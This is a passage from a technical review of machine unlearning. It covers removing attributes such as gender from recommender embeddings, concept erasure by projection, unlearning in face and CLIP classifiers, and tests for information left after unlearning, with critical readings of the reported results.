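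The second version compares the groups as wholes, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two vectors,

κ(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖² / 2*σ*²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant *σ* sets how quickly it falls. The squared MMD is the average similarity among women, plus the average among men, minus twice the average between a woman and a man. If those averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the two groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and it is zero. Individual users can stay far apart, so this loss has no reason to squeeze the groups into spikes. XGBoost's accuracy on MovieLens-1M fell to 50.3%.

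Chen and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the first, extended the method to attributes with more than two values. For eight countries, they compare each country's users with a random sample of all users, which requires computing eight distances rather than the 28 needed to compare every pair of countries.

They also replaced *ℓ*ᵣ. The 2023 version penalised changes to the vectors, but a small change can reorder a user's recommendations while a large one leaves them alone. The new version penalises changes to each user's original top 20. If film A ranked just above film B, the penalty for that pair is

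max(0, score of B − score of A + margin),

so it is zero as long as A stays ahead by the margin. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the vectors 300 times and compared both penalties with how similar the recommendation lists remained. The correlation was −0.77 for the new penalty and −0.26 for the old one, where −1 would be ideal.

The table gives results for one of the two recommenders they tested. The hit rate is the share of users whose top ten recommendations included an item held back from training.

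| Attribute | Chance | Attacker, before → after | Hit rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (films) | 50% | 76.0% → 50.4% | 11.2% → 11.0% |
| Age, three groups (films) | 33.3% | 60.6% → 33.3% | 11.2% → 10.9% |
| Country, eight groups (music) | 12.5% | 42.6% → 12.5% | 2.6% → 2.3% |
| Anonymised attribute, two groups (short videos) | 50% | 82.4% → 55.9% | 3.2% → 3.2% |

They tried nine kinds of attacker on gender in the film data, including XGBoost, and none scored above 51.5% after the edit.

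Plain retraining cannot remove the attribute, but retraining from scratch did about as well as unlearning when Chen and colleagues added the MMD loss to the training objective. Unlearning was faster, taking 73 seconds to remove age from the film recommender, compared with 944 for retraining with the added loss. An operator without the old ratings could also use unlearning but not retraining.

Both approaches require the attribute values of many users at once. *FedAU2* (2025) addresses recommenders that keep each user's data on the user's own device, so the operator can't compare groups this way. A security team has a similar problem if it never recorded which store each of its training apps came from.

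### How much the attacker results prove

Li, Zheng and colleagues reran the 2023 experiments in *Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025), and some results were weaker. For the recommender LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, the MMD method originally lowered the neural attacker's accuracy from 70.8% to 52.3%, but in the rerun it lowered accuracy only from 72.3% to 66.2%. The first method failed again, with the XGBoost attacker scoring above 97% in five of six tests.

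All these studies treat a lower attacker score as better, which is wrong once the score falls below chance. In one test in the rerun, on a smaller set of film ratings, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.36. An attacker with a few extra labelled users could notice the pattern and reverse every answer, which would give an AUC of 0.64, not far below the original. The operator should therefore aim for an AUC of 0.5, which is equivalent to chance.

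The recommendations themselves may also reveal the attribute. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports up to 76.4% accuracy in inferring gender from the lists alone on MovieLens-1M. About 72% of that dataset's users are men, so always guessing "male" would be nearly as accurate unless the test used equal numbers of men and women. Chen and colleagues' penalty helps preserve whatever the lists do reveal, because it keeps each user's top 20 unchanged.

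### Several attributes at once

Removing gender from user vectors and then removing age can bring gender back, because the second edit moves the vectors without regard to the first. *LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making a separate copy of the vectors for each attribute and removing only that attribute from it. The copies are then combined in a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. When users ask for another attribute to be removed, the operator makes one more copy and recomputes the weights.

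For each copy, LEGO minimises the mutual information between the vectors and the attribute, which measures how much seeing a vector reduces an attacker's uncertainty about the attribute. Calculating it exactly is impractical, so LEGO trains a small neural network to predict the attribute from the vectors, and adjusts the vectors to make those predictions uninformative. After each step, LEGO pulls the vectors back if they have moved further than a fixed distance *ε* from the originals.

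The averaging step can partly restore the attributes removed from each copy. Suppose one entry of a user's vector encodes gender, with value *g*, and another encodes age, with value *a*. The copy without gender holds (0, *a*) and the copy without age holds (*g*, 0). Their average is (*g*/2, *a*/2), which contains both attributes at half strength. The results on MovieLens-1M are consistent with this. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the attributes, for a recommender called NCF.

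| Attributes removed | Chance | Before | One after another | LEGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.0% | 76.1% | 51.3% | 47.5% |
| Gender and age | 41.7% | 71.9% | 61.1% | 56.3% |
| Gender, age and occupation | 29.4% | 51.3% | 42.2% | 41.6% |

LEGO did better than Chen and colleagues' method applied to one attribute after another, but the attacker kept about half of its advantage over guessing when there were two or three attributes to remove. In a separate test with LightGCN, the attacker identified gender 51.2% of the time after LEGO removed gender alone, and 55.1% after it removed gender and occupation together. The attacker was less accurate on a smaller dataset, where its accuracy for gender and age fell below chance on two of the three recommenders.

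Yu and colleagues present a theorem as a guarantee that LEGO protects all the attributes. For *k* attributes, it limits the difference in total mutual information between LEGO and a version that removes everything jointly to

2*kL*(*C* + 2*ε*),

where *C* is a cap on the size of the original vectors and *L* measures how quickly mutual information can change as vectors move. The limit stays at 2*kLC* even if *ε* is zero, and the joint version may leak as well. With LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, the estimated mutual information was 0.79 for LEGO and 0.75 for the joint version. The two are close, as the theorem suggests, but neither is near zero. (The estimates are meant as upper limits, so the true values may be lower.)

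LEGO's main attraction is that it removes several attributes in about the time it takes to remove one, and it reduces recommendation quality less than the sequential method does (by 3.4% on average, compared with 5.6%).

### Erasing a direction

These methods edit a stored table of user vectors. A malware detector has no such table, because it computes a new representation for every app. Removing the attribute therefore requires a rule that works on any representation. The simplest such rule is a projection, which removes one direction from the representation.

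Suppose a detector represents each app by two numbers, and the operator knows which store four of the apps came from.

| Store | Representation | First number minus second | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unofficial | (3, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) |
| Unofficial | (5, 3) | 2 | (4, 4) |
| Reputable | (1, 3) | −2 | (2, 2) |
| Reputable | (3, 5) | −2 | (4, 4) |

Apps from the unofficial store average (4, 2) and apps from the reputable one average (2, 4), so the stores differ along the direction (1, −1). An app's position along that direction depends on its first number minus its second. The projection removes this difference by subtracting half of it from the first number and adding half to the second, which moves both stores' averages to (3, 3). The sum of the two numbers doesn't change, so a detector that flags apps with a sum above 6 gives the same answers as before.

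Real representations have hundreds of entries that vary together, and removing the plain difference between averages can change them more than necessary. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the edit that makes the smallest average squared change. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it, a representation *x* becomes

*x* − Σ^(1/2) *P* Σ^(−1/2) (*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Reading from the right, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the space so that every direction varies equally and independently, picks out the part that separates the groups (*P*), returns it to the original scale and subtracts it from *x*. An attribute with two values costs at most one direction. In the table, the relevant directions already vary independently, so LEACE gives the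 same result as the plain projection.

If the operator knows the attribute for every input at run time, they can make an even smaller edit that moves each group's average to the overall average and leaves the variation within groups unchanged.

### What a linear guarantee covers

After LEACE, the groups have the same average representation, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the representation and gives every app the same probability. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. The guarantee applies to data with the same averages as the data used to calculate the edit, so concept drift could weaken it, and the operator would then need new examples with known stores.

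Other kinds of classifier may still recover the attribute. Suppose both reputable apps in the example had started at (2, 4). The projection would move them to (3, 3), while the unofficial apps would still end up at (2, 2) and (4, 4). Both groups would average (3, 3), but the rule "unofficial unless both numbers are 3" would identify every app's store. A neural network with one hidden layer can learn this rule. A straight cut between (3, 3) and (4, 4) would also get three of the four right, which is possible because the guarantee concerns average loss, not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes a similar gap for AUC.

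The same paper distinguishes equality over the whole dataset from equality within each class of the main task, which matters for malware. Suppose one entry of the representation is 5 for every malicious app and 1 for every benign one, regardless of store. If 80% of apps from the unofficial store are malicious and 20% of those from the reputable store are, the entry averages 4.2 for unofficial apps and 1.8 for reputable ones. With equally many apps from each store, the version of LEACE that knows the store would subtract 1.2 from unofficial apps and add 1.2 to reputable ones. Malicious apps would then have 3.8 or 6.2 depending on their store, so the edit would create a difference between them. If this were the only entry, ordinary LEACE would set it to 3 for every app, leaving nothing to detect malware with.

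A later method, SPLINCE, keeps the linear guarantee while preserving the covariance between the representation and the main task's label. It would suit this case better, although it must also leave in place whatever the store and the label share. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an older alternative, RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to detect the attribute and a projection to hide it from that predictor.

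A representation is protected against all classifiers only if it is statistically independent of the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* uses the term "distributional erasure" for methods that aim for this independence. Minimizing the MMD loss or LEGO's mutual information has the same aim, since each is zero only when the groups have identical distributions. But neither method has a simple formula like LEACE's, and the operator has to judge the result by attacking it. The XGBoost result with the first loss of Li and colleagues is a good reason to try several kinds of attacker.

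### Suppressing a fact in a multimodal model

An operator can also apply a projection while a model is running. Steering changes a generative model's internal values as it runs. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE, assuming the values average zero and vary equally and independently.

In *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (August 2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues introduced CLRP, which applies this idea to language models that also accept images. They fine-tuned models on profiles of invented people, then tried to make the models withhold one fact about a person, such as the school they attended, while still answering other questions about that person. These attributes were in the fine-tuning data, so they were not latent, but the method is still relevant because it edits a representation that mixes the target attribute with information worth keeping.

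CLRP first tests ten layers, using up to eight pairs of questions, and picks the one where the fact has the most effect. For each pair, it runs the model on a question about the school and then on another question, such as one about the same person's job. It copies part of one layer's output from the first run into the second. If this makes the model more likely to name the school, that layer carries the fact.

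At that layer, it finds 20 directions in which representations vary a lot for questions about the target and little for questions about facts to keep. If the columns of *V* are those directions, the layer's output *h* becomes *hP*, with

*P* = (1 + *ε*)*I* − *VV*ᵀ

and *ε* = 0.01. A component of size 10 along one of the 20 directions shrinks to 0.1, and a component of size 10 in any other direction grows to 10.1. The weights don't change.

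The next table averages the results over three kinds of fact for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, after requests covering 5% of the profiles. Overlap measures how closely a free-form answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. Values in the last column should be high, and those in the other columns should be low.

| Method | Target: fill in the blank | Target: multiple choice | Target: overlap | Other facts about the same person: overlap |
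|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 33.3% | 30.7% | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Ascent plus training on retained facts | 13.3% | 30.7% | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Preference optimisation | 18.7% | 29.3% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| CLRP | 2.7% | 29.3% | 0.35 | 0.37 |

CLRP's large lead in the first column, on which the paper bases its headline results, is weak evidence about the projection. According to the appendix, the program in this test directly lowers the model's scores for the words of the correct answer, and does so only for questions about the target. In multiple choice, CLRP did no better than preference optimisation. In free answers, it forgot slightly more of the target than gradient ascent did and kept other facts equally well. The other two methods forgot much more of the target but also damaged the other facts.

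For free answers, CLRP also applies the change at 1.35 or 2 times its normal strength. At double strength, a component of 10 along a target direction becomes 10 − 2 × 9.9 = −9.8. This reverses the component instead of removing it, so a probe trained on the altered representations could detect it as easily as before.

### Suppression and removal

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that CLRP suppresses information without erasing it. They did not test whether a determined attacker could extract the facts, or whether further training would bring them back. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the projection.

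In a simple classifier, the operator can make a projection permanent by building it into the next layer's weights. Suppose the detector in the two-number example scores an app as twice its first number, with output weights (2, 0). The projection replaces both numbers with their average, which makes the score equal to their sum. Changing the output weights to (1, 1) gives the same scores with no extra step at run time. But the earlier layers still compute the original two numbers, and anyone who can read them can work out the store.

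Recommender edits go further because the new user vectors replace the old ones, which the operator can then delete. LEGO partly loses this advantage if the operator keeps the separate copies for future requests, because the copy without gender may still reveal age, and vice versa.

How much removal is needed depends on the purpose. A user who wants to hide their gender needs protection from anyone who might obtain the vectors. A security team that wants its detector to stop counting a reputable store as evidence that an app is safe mainly needs the verdicts to change, and suppression could be enough if the team controls the software that runs the model. None of these experiments used security data. A suitable test would compare how much malware from the reputable store the detector catches before and after the edit, and check that false alarms had not risen for harmless apps from either store.

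## Unlearning attributes in face and image classifiers

A face classifier may report several attributes at once, such as gender, age and hair colour. Unlike in the earlier app store example, each attribute has its own label in the training data and its own output. An operator could easily delete the gender output, but the layers beneath it would have to stay because the other outputs depend on them, and those layers would still contain information about gender.

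### One image, several labels

Suppose a network computes one value, *h*, from the amount of hair in a photograph. It scores "female" as 2*h* − 3 and "bald" as 1 − *h*, and a score above zero means yes. If the operator removes gender by setting the weights behind *h* to zero, the scores become −3 and 1 for every photograph, so the network classifies everyone as male and bald.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning*, estimate the size of such side effects. When the forget set is small, retraining without it changes the loss on a retained label by about

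*ρ* ∇ℓᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*_f.

Here *ρ* is the size of the forget set relative to the retain set, ∇ℓ is the gradient for the retained label, ∇*L*_f is the average gradient for the forget set, and *H* is the Hessian for the retained data. The product can be large when both labels depend on the same weights. Because the formula describes retraining, even a perfect unlearning method would have some side effects.

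Approximate methods can have much larger side effects. Huang and colleagues trained a network on indoor photographs labeled with the object at each point, its depth, and the direction its surface faces. They then had the network unlearn only the object labels for 10% of the photographs. SSD, which had removed backdoors well in Goel and colleagues' tests, lowered the accuracy of depth estimates on the other photographs from 85.7% to 49.3%.

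Their own method kept it at 85.0%. The method gives each kind of label its own set of directions in which the weights may move, and subtracts from the forgetting gradient any part that lines up with the gradient for retained data. For example, if the forgetting gradient is (3, 1) and the retained one is (1, 0), the update uses (0, 1).

Attributes that tend to occur together cause another difficulty. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports tests of LEACE, the projection from the previous section, on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the leakage about the attribute it was supposed to erase when an attacker already knew another attribute of the face.

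### Weight filtering and weight pruning

In *I Forgot About You* (2025), Hossain, Marasco and colleagues proposed two ways to remove one attribute from a face classifier. They trained networks to recognise ten attributes, including gender, baldness and brown hair, and then removed gender.

Weight filtering scores each weight by the size of its loss gradient, |∂*L*/∂*w*|, for the gender label. It compares this score with the weight's scores for the other attributes to select which weights to replace with zero or random noise. Fine-tuning then restores accuracy on the other attributes, while keeping each altered weight within a distance *ε* of its new value. Reducing *ε* increases forgetting but lowers accuracy on the other attributes. When Hossain and colleagues reduced it from 1.0 to 0.1, their forgetting score for gender rose from 70% to 95%, and accuracy on brown hair fell from 90% to 85%.

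Weight pruning is faster because it uses only the diagonal of the Hessian. Its score for a weight is

*α*|∂*L*/∂*w*| + *β*(½*H*ᵢᵢ*w*²),

where the second term estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight became zero. The method sets the lowest-scoring quarter of the weights to zero, shrinks the middle half and fine-tunes the top quarter gently.

This rule seems reversed. If the score measures how much a weight matters for gender, zeroing the lowest quarter removes the weights that matter least for it. The printed formula for weight filtering has the same problem, although elsewhere the paper describes zeroing the weights above the threshold. Anyone who wants to use either method should check the published code.

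The table gives results for CelebA. The first column of numbers is for a ResNet-18, and the second shows how often an attacker inferred the removed attribute.

| | Accuracy on the other attributes | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.3% | – |
| Retrained without gender | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| SCRUB | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| SalUn (edits the weights most relevant to the forget set) | 89.0% | 84.0% |
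| Weight filtering | 93.2% | 65.0% |
| Weight pruning | 95.1% | 46.0% |

Pruning preserved the other attributes better than retraining did. But leaving out one label shouldn't lower a retrained network's accuracy on the others by 4.5 points, so the baseline may have been poorly trained. The attacker's 46% accuracy after pruning is also a slightly worse result than the 50.1% after retraining, because reversing the attacker's answers would give 54%.

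The attack also looks weak. The edited networks still recognise beards and baldness, which are much more common in men, so anyone who read those two outputs should be able to guess gender more than half the time.

Hossain and colleagues' main claim is that predictions of the forgotten attribute fell to 0.11%, but this figure is not in any of the paper's tables. They call it near-random, which for a yes-or-no attribute would be about 50%. A rate of 0.11% may only mean that the gender output was now almost always "no".

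Pruning took 12 seconds on CelebA, 27 times faster than retraining, so it saved about five minutes. On VGGFace2, which has 3.31 million photographs, pruning was 35.5 times faster than retraining.

### Unlearning misleading cues

Sometimes the attribute is harmless and the operator only wants the classifier to stop using it as a shortcut. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025) tested this on three kinds of cue in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*. In CUB-200, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, some species appear mostly at a distance. In CIFAR-10, they put a red patch on half of the training images of birds. In CelebA, smiling women far outnumber smiling men, so a network may use gender to recognise a smile.

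The researchers compared retraining without the biased examples with four methods that edit the trained network. Gradient ascent and SCRUB work much as described earlier. LoRA freezes the network and trains small added matrices. The fourth method, Fast Model Debiasing, uses counterfactual examples, such as the same bird with the patch masked. The researchers did not test this method on CelebA, where such examples are hard to make.

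Their percentage gains measure how much the demographic parity gap shrank. This gap is the difference between groups in how often the model gives a given answer. If a network labels 60% of women and 40% of men as smiling, the gap is 20 points, and a 90% gain would reduce it to 2 points. The table shows the method with the largest gain on each dataset.

| | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
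| Method with the largest gain | Fast Model Debiasing | LoRA | Gradient ascent |
| Fall in the gap | 94.9% | 30.3% | 97.4% |
| Fall in the gap after retraining | 94.5% | 83.3% | −29.6% (the gap grew) |
| Test accuracy, before → after unlearning | 78.7% → 65.1% | 85.5% → 79.0% | 94.2% → 50.9% |
| Time, unlearning / retraining | 249 / 222 seconds | 198 / 210 seconds | 80 / 1,310 seconds |

The table contradicts Aylapuram and colleagues' description of the accuracy loss as minimal. The network with the 97.4% gain on CelebA was right about smiles only half the time. A network that labeled every face "not smiling" would have no gap. The paper also omits the size of the original gaps, so a large percentage gain could be a small absolute change.

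On CUB-200, the forget set contained all images of distant birds. Retraining without these images lowered accuracy on distant birds from 80.7% to 17.7%. This counts as successful forgetting, but a birdwatcher would want the model to recognize them. Retraining was also faster than all four alternatives on that dataset. SCRUB has a further disadvantage here because Aylapuram and colleagues used the retrained network as its teacher, and an operator who already had that network could deploy it instead.

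A model can also give an answer at equal rates across groups while its error rates differ between them. On CelebA, SCRUB reduced the parity gap by 57.6% but widened the gap in equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, by 71%.

Worst-group accuracy is a more useful measure, because a network can't improve it by performing equally badly on every group. *Association Restoration Test* (Lu and Ji, 2026) applied it to three shortcuts: a bird's background, the gender of a person whose hair colour the network must judge, and whether a dog is indoors. It adapted four unlearning methods to make the shortcut unpredictable within each class. The table gives the best result of the four on each dataset, which favours unlearning.

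| Worst-group accuracy | Birds (Waterbirds) | Hair colour (CelebA) | Dogs (SpuCoDogs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 11.8% | 36.7% | 33.4% |
| Best unlearning method | 38.9% | 82.8% | 70.6% |
| Retraining with balanced groups | 50.3% | 80.6% | 77.4% |
| Retraining only the final classifier (DFR) | 81.3% | 81.7% | 86.0% |

Unlearning helped on all three datasets, but retraining only the final layer did far better on two of them and about as well on the third. The cues also remained readable in the networks' internal layers. An operator with a few examples from every group would do well to try retraining the final layer first.

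### Forgetting "young woman" in CLIP

When an operator removes a whole group, the inputs that belonged to it still need an answer. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) studied where those answers go in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*. They used CLIP, which converts images and phrases into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96.

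The researchers used CLIP to match each CelebA face to the most similar of four phrases, such as "a photo of a young woman". They then made it forget young women, the largest group. Their simplest method, prompt erasure, replaces that phrase's vector with zeros. Suppose a young woman's face has similarities of 0.27 to "young woman", 0.25 to "old woman", 0.21 to "young man" and 0.19 to "old man". After the erasure, CLIP picks "old woman", the next most similar phrase, without having learned anything new.

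The second choice depends on how CLIP represents faces. The average representation of young women has a cosine similarity of 0.945 with that of older women and 0.885 with that of young men. CLIP therefore separates faces more by gender than by age, and the error moves to the nearest remaining group. These figures support the explanation but don't prove it, because they compare images with images, whereas the classifier compares images with phrases.

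Haruna and colleagues also tried a projection and prompt reweighting, which mixes some of the forgotten phrase into the other three. They report changes in accuracy, which are enough to calculate the accuracies themselves. The figures are for ViT-B/32, which needs the least computation of the three versions of CLIP.

| Accuracy on | Original | Prompt erasure | Prompt reweighting | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
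| Young women | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 64.3% |
| Older women | 25.8% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| Young men | 92.4% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 62.6% |
| Older men | 45.4% | 45.4% | 74.2% | 11.0% |

The 71-point rise for older women was a correction for them, although Haruna and colleagues describe it as bias moving from one group to another. Prompt erasure doesn't change the other phrases, so CLIP must previously have labelled the older women whose labels changed "young woman". The young women are harmed, because all of them now get a wrong label. The paper illustrates their reassignment to "old woman" with an example face and a map of the representations, but it doesn't report how many were reassigned to each group.

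The projection removed only about a third of the classifier's ability to recognise young women, and it badly damaged recognition of both groups of men. Haruna and colleagues conclude that no linear method could make a classifier forget the group completely, because the group's average representation is too close to those of the others. This conclusion is too strong, since LEACE can equalise two groups' averages however close they start. Hiding a face's group also doesn't stop a classifier from predicting "young woman".

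### Retraining moves errors too

Retraining a network without a class can also cause it to assign images of that class to the nearest remaining one. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) retrained a CIFAR-10 network without cars, and it classified most cars as trucks. They then trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from the network's truck score alone. It accepted 90% of cars as trucks with the retrained network, 77% after fine-tuning, 17% after gradient ascent and 10% after SCRUB. If retraining is the standard, a network that has unlearned cars should confuse them with trucks, and failure to do so reveals that it was once trained to tell them apart.

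Their own method fine-tunes the network towards the answers a retrained one would probably give. To estimate those answers, it removes the forgotten class's probability, multiplies each remaining probability by exp(*βs*), where *s* is that class's similarity to the forgotten one, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a network gives an image of a car probabilities of 0.90 for car, 0.06 for truck, 0.03 for aeroplane and 0.01 for cat. If car is forgotten, rescaling alone would give truck 0.60. With *β* = 10 and similarities of 0.3 for truck, 0.1 for aeroplane and 0 for cat, truck gets 0.93. With this method, the small classifier accepted 84% of cars, close to the figure for retraining. Peng et al. also redistribute a removed label's probability, but they filter the outputs and leave the weights unchanged.

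Forgetting one class can also lower accuracy on similar classes that the model should retain. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, point out that an average over all the retained data can hide this harm. For example, CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 families of five. If forgetting one class lowered accuracy on the other four in its family by 25 points, average accuracy on the 99 remaining classes would fall by only one point.

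### A possible consequence for detectors

None of these experiments used security data, so any lesson for detectors is an inference. Suppose a malware detector sorts apps into several malware families and a benign class, and analysts remove a spyware family they consider obsolete. The detector will still flag that family's apps, under the wrong name, if they most resemble another malware family, but it may pass them as benign if they most resemble harmless parental-control apps.

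The change would barely show in overall accuracy. If the family made up 1% of the test apps, missing all of them would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point, and not at all if the operator had also deleted the family from the test set. The operator should therefore keep those samples for testing and count how many the detector assigns to each class before and after the edit.

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned image classifiers assigned forgotten images to the remaining classes with much lower confidence than they gave to genuine members of those classes. A detector could send low-confidence "benign" verdicts to an analyst, although unfamiliar harmless apps would probably trigger the same check.

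## What remains inside a model after unlearning, and how it is tested

A network that has unlearned cars may call them trucks but still keep its internal representation of a car. Anyone who checks only the network's answers will miss this residual information. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes and found that they often kept enough information for a new final layer to recognise those classes.

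### How a network stops naming a class

The final layer of a typical network holds a list of weights for each class. It multiplies each list by the input's representation, entry by entry, adds up the results and picks the class with the highest total. Late in training, networks tend to show neural collapse, in which the representations of each class gather tightly around their average and the weights for that class point in the same direction as the average.

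Suppose a malware detector represents spyware near (1, 0), ransomware near (−0.5, 0.9) and benign apps near (−0.5, −0.9), and uses the same three vectors as its classification weights. A spyware app at (1, 0) scores 1 for spyware and −0.5 for each of the other classes. If unlearning changes only the spyware weights, to (−1, 0), the app scores −1 for spyware and still −0.5 for the others, so the detector gives it another label. But the app's representation is still (1, 0), far from the other two classes, and anyone who restores the old weights gets the spyware class back.

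Gao and colleagues proved that gradient ascent on one class, combined with ordinary training on the rest, reverses that class's weights in this way. The proof assumes that the network has fully collapsed and that the class averages stay fixed. In their real networks, the weights for the forgotten class also moved away from its average, while those for the other classes stayed close to theirs.

They also ran seven unlearning methods on the final layer alone, which leaves the representation unchanged. When they unlearned one CIFAR-10 class, every method cut accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less, while accuracy on the other classes stayed between 93.1% and 94.5%, compared with 94.0% before. By the usual measures, this is nearly perfect unlearning. Accuracy on the forget set can therefore show that a model has stopped giving an answer, but not that it has lost the information behind it.

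When the operator deletes scattered samples instead of a class, accuracy on them should also match a retrained network's rather than fall to zero. In *ESC*, a 2025 conference paper, Lee, Park and colleagues deleted a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. A network retrained without them still classified 95.6% of them correctly, because it had learned from similar images. After unlearning with the paper's method, also called ESC, the figure was 100%, a sign that the network retained information about the deleted images.

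### What a linear probe recovers

A linear probe is a new final layer that a tester trains while keeping the rest of the network frozen. Gao and colleagues trained the probe on all the original training images, including those the model was meant to forget. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the larger ResNet-50 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives accuracy on test images of the forgotten classes.

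| | CIFAR-10, 1 class forgotten: network's own answers | CIFAR-10, 1 class: probe | CIFAR-100, 1 class: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 66.1% |
| Retrained without the classes | 0% | 77.4% | 85.2% | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 47.7% | 89.7% | 73.8% | 63.8% |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the other classes | 0% | 67.1% | 67.2% | 54.7% |
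| SVD (suppresses directions the class uses) | 0% | 61.8% | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Random labels for the forgotten images | 0% | 92.5% | 79.0% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% | 77.8% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.9% |
| UNSIR (trains on harmful noise, then repairs) | 0.5% | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.1% |

The most striking results are for random labels and SalUn on CIFAR-10. Neither network still predicted the unlearned class, but a probe identified it almost as well as the original network had.

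The other rows should be compared with the row for retraining, because a retrained network can use what it learned about other classes to separate a class it never saw. For example, a network that distinguishes trucks from ships probably responds to wheels, which helps a probe pick out cars. On CIFAR-100, the probe did better on the retrained network than on any of the unlearned ones, so that column contains no evidence of residual information. On CIFAR-10, it did better on the retrained network than on three of the seven unlearned ones.

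The evidence is much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the probe recognised 55% to 64% of images from the forgotten classes after unlearning and only 30% after retraining. Across all six combinations of dataset and number of classes that Gao and colleagues tested, the probe did better on the unlearned network than on the retrained one in 32 of 42 comparisons. The illusion in their title is real, but comparing the probe's accuracy with zero, instead of with its accuracy on the retrained network, would exaggerate it.

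A high probe score shows that the information is available in the model, but it may not have come from the forgotten data. The tester trains the probe on labelled examples, which may be enough to recover the information from a good general-purpose representation. A low score shows only that classifiers as simple as the probe can't recover it. In the earlier example of apps from two stores, a projection gave both groups the same average, but a small neural network could still identify every app's store.

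To prevent unlearning methods from changing only the final layer, Gao and colleagues set each class's weights in that layer to match the class's average representation before each pass through the data, then freeze them. The unlearning method can then reduce accuracy on the forgotten class only by changing earlier layers.

With this remedy, the probe's accuracy after UNSIR on one CIFAR-10 class fell from 85.3% to 31.2%, while the network remained 91.8% accurate on the other classes. Only one of the five methods, UNSIR, fell below retraining in all six settings, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. With random labels, the probe still identified 85.7% of the forgotten images, and the network classified 80.7% of them correctly. Even with UNSIR, the network still classified 12.9% of them correctly, so an operator would have to delete the class's output as well.

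### Membership inference, clustering and relearning

Le, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *DECAF*, compared several other tests on ResNet-18 networks that had unlearned one class of CIFAR-10. DECAF, their own method, needs only the images to forget. It adds noise to them and trains the network to minimise

mean probability of the forgotten class − *λH*,

where *H* is the entropy of the average prediction over a batch. Entropy is highest when the predictions are spread evenly over the classes, so this term discourages the network from moving all the forgotten images into one other class. The constant *λ* sets its strength.

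| | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | Membership attack | Change in silhouette, 9 → 10 clusters | Clustering verdict | Relearning index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 77.3% | 51.7% | −0.004 | Safe | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned | 30.8% | 82.5% | 59.7% | +0.001 | Unsafe | 0.10 |
| FCS (contrasts representations) | 9.0% | 84.5% | 69.3% | −0.013 | Safe | 0.04 |
| MSG (edits selected weights) | 15.2% | 71.7% | 55.8% | −0.005 | Unsafe | 0.02 |
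| Gradient ascent | 18.5% | 37.1% | 54.8% | −0.003 | Unsafe | 0.10 |
| DECAF | 0.1% | 79.4% | 58.4% | −0.002 | Safe | 0.38 |

The membership inference attack described earlier suits a privacy request about a particular sample, but it is a poor guide to whether a network can still recognise a class, so Gao and colleagues left it out. A damaged network can also score well on this test. Gradient ascent came closest to the retrained network's score, but the network it produced correctly classified only 37.1% of images from the other classes.

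Sometimes the attack does not work. In the CIFAR-100 tests of ESC, it scored 49.2% on the original network, which had been trained on the images to be forgotten, and 63.2% on the network retrained without them. A working attack would have scored higher on the original network, so this one could not measure forgetting.

The clustering test needs no labels. Le and colleagues grouped the representations from the network's second-to-last layer into nine clusters and then ten, and measured how well each grouping fitted. If ten clusters fit better, the forgotten class may still have its own cluster. Their verdicts match a rule that a network is safe only if three measures of fit, including the silhouette coefficient, all get worse with the tenth cluster.

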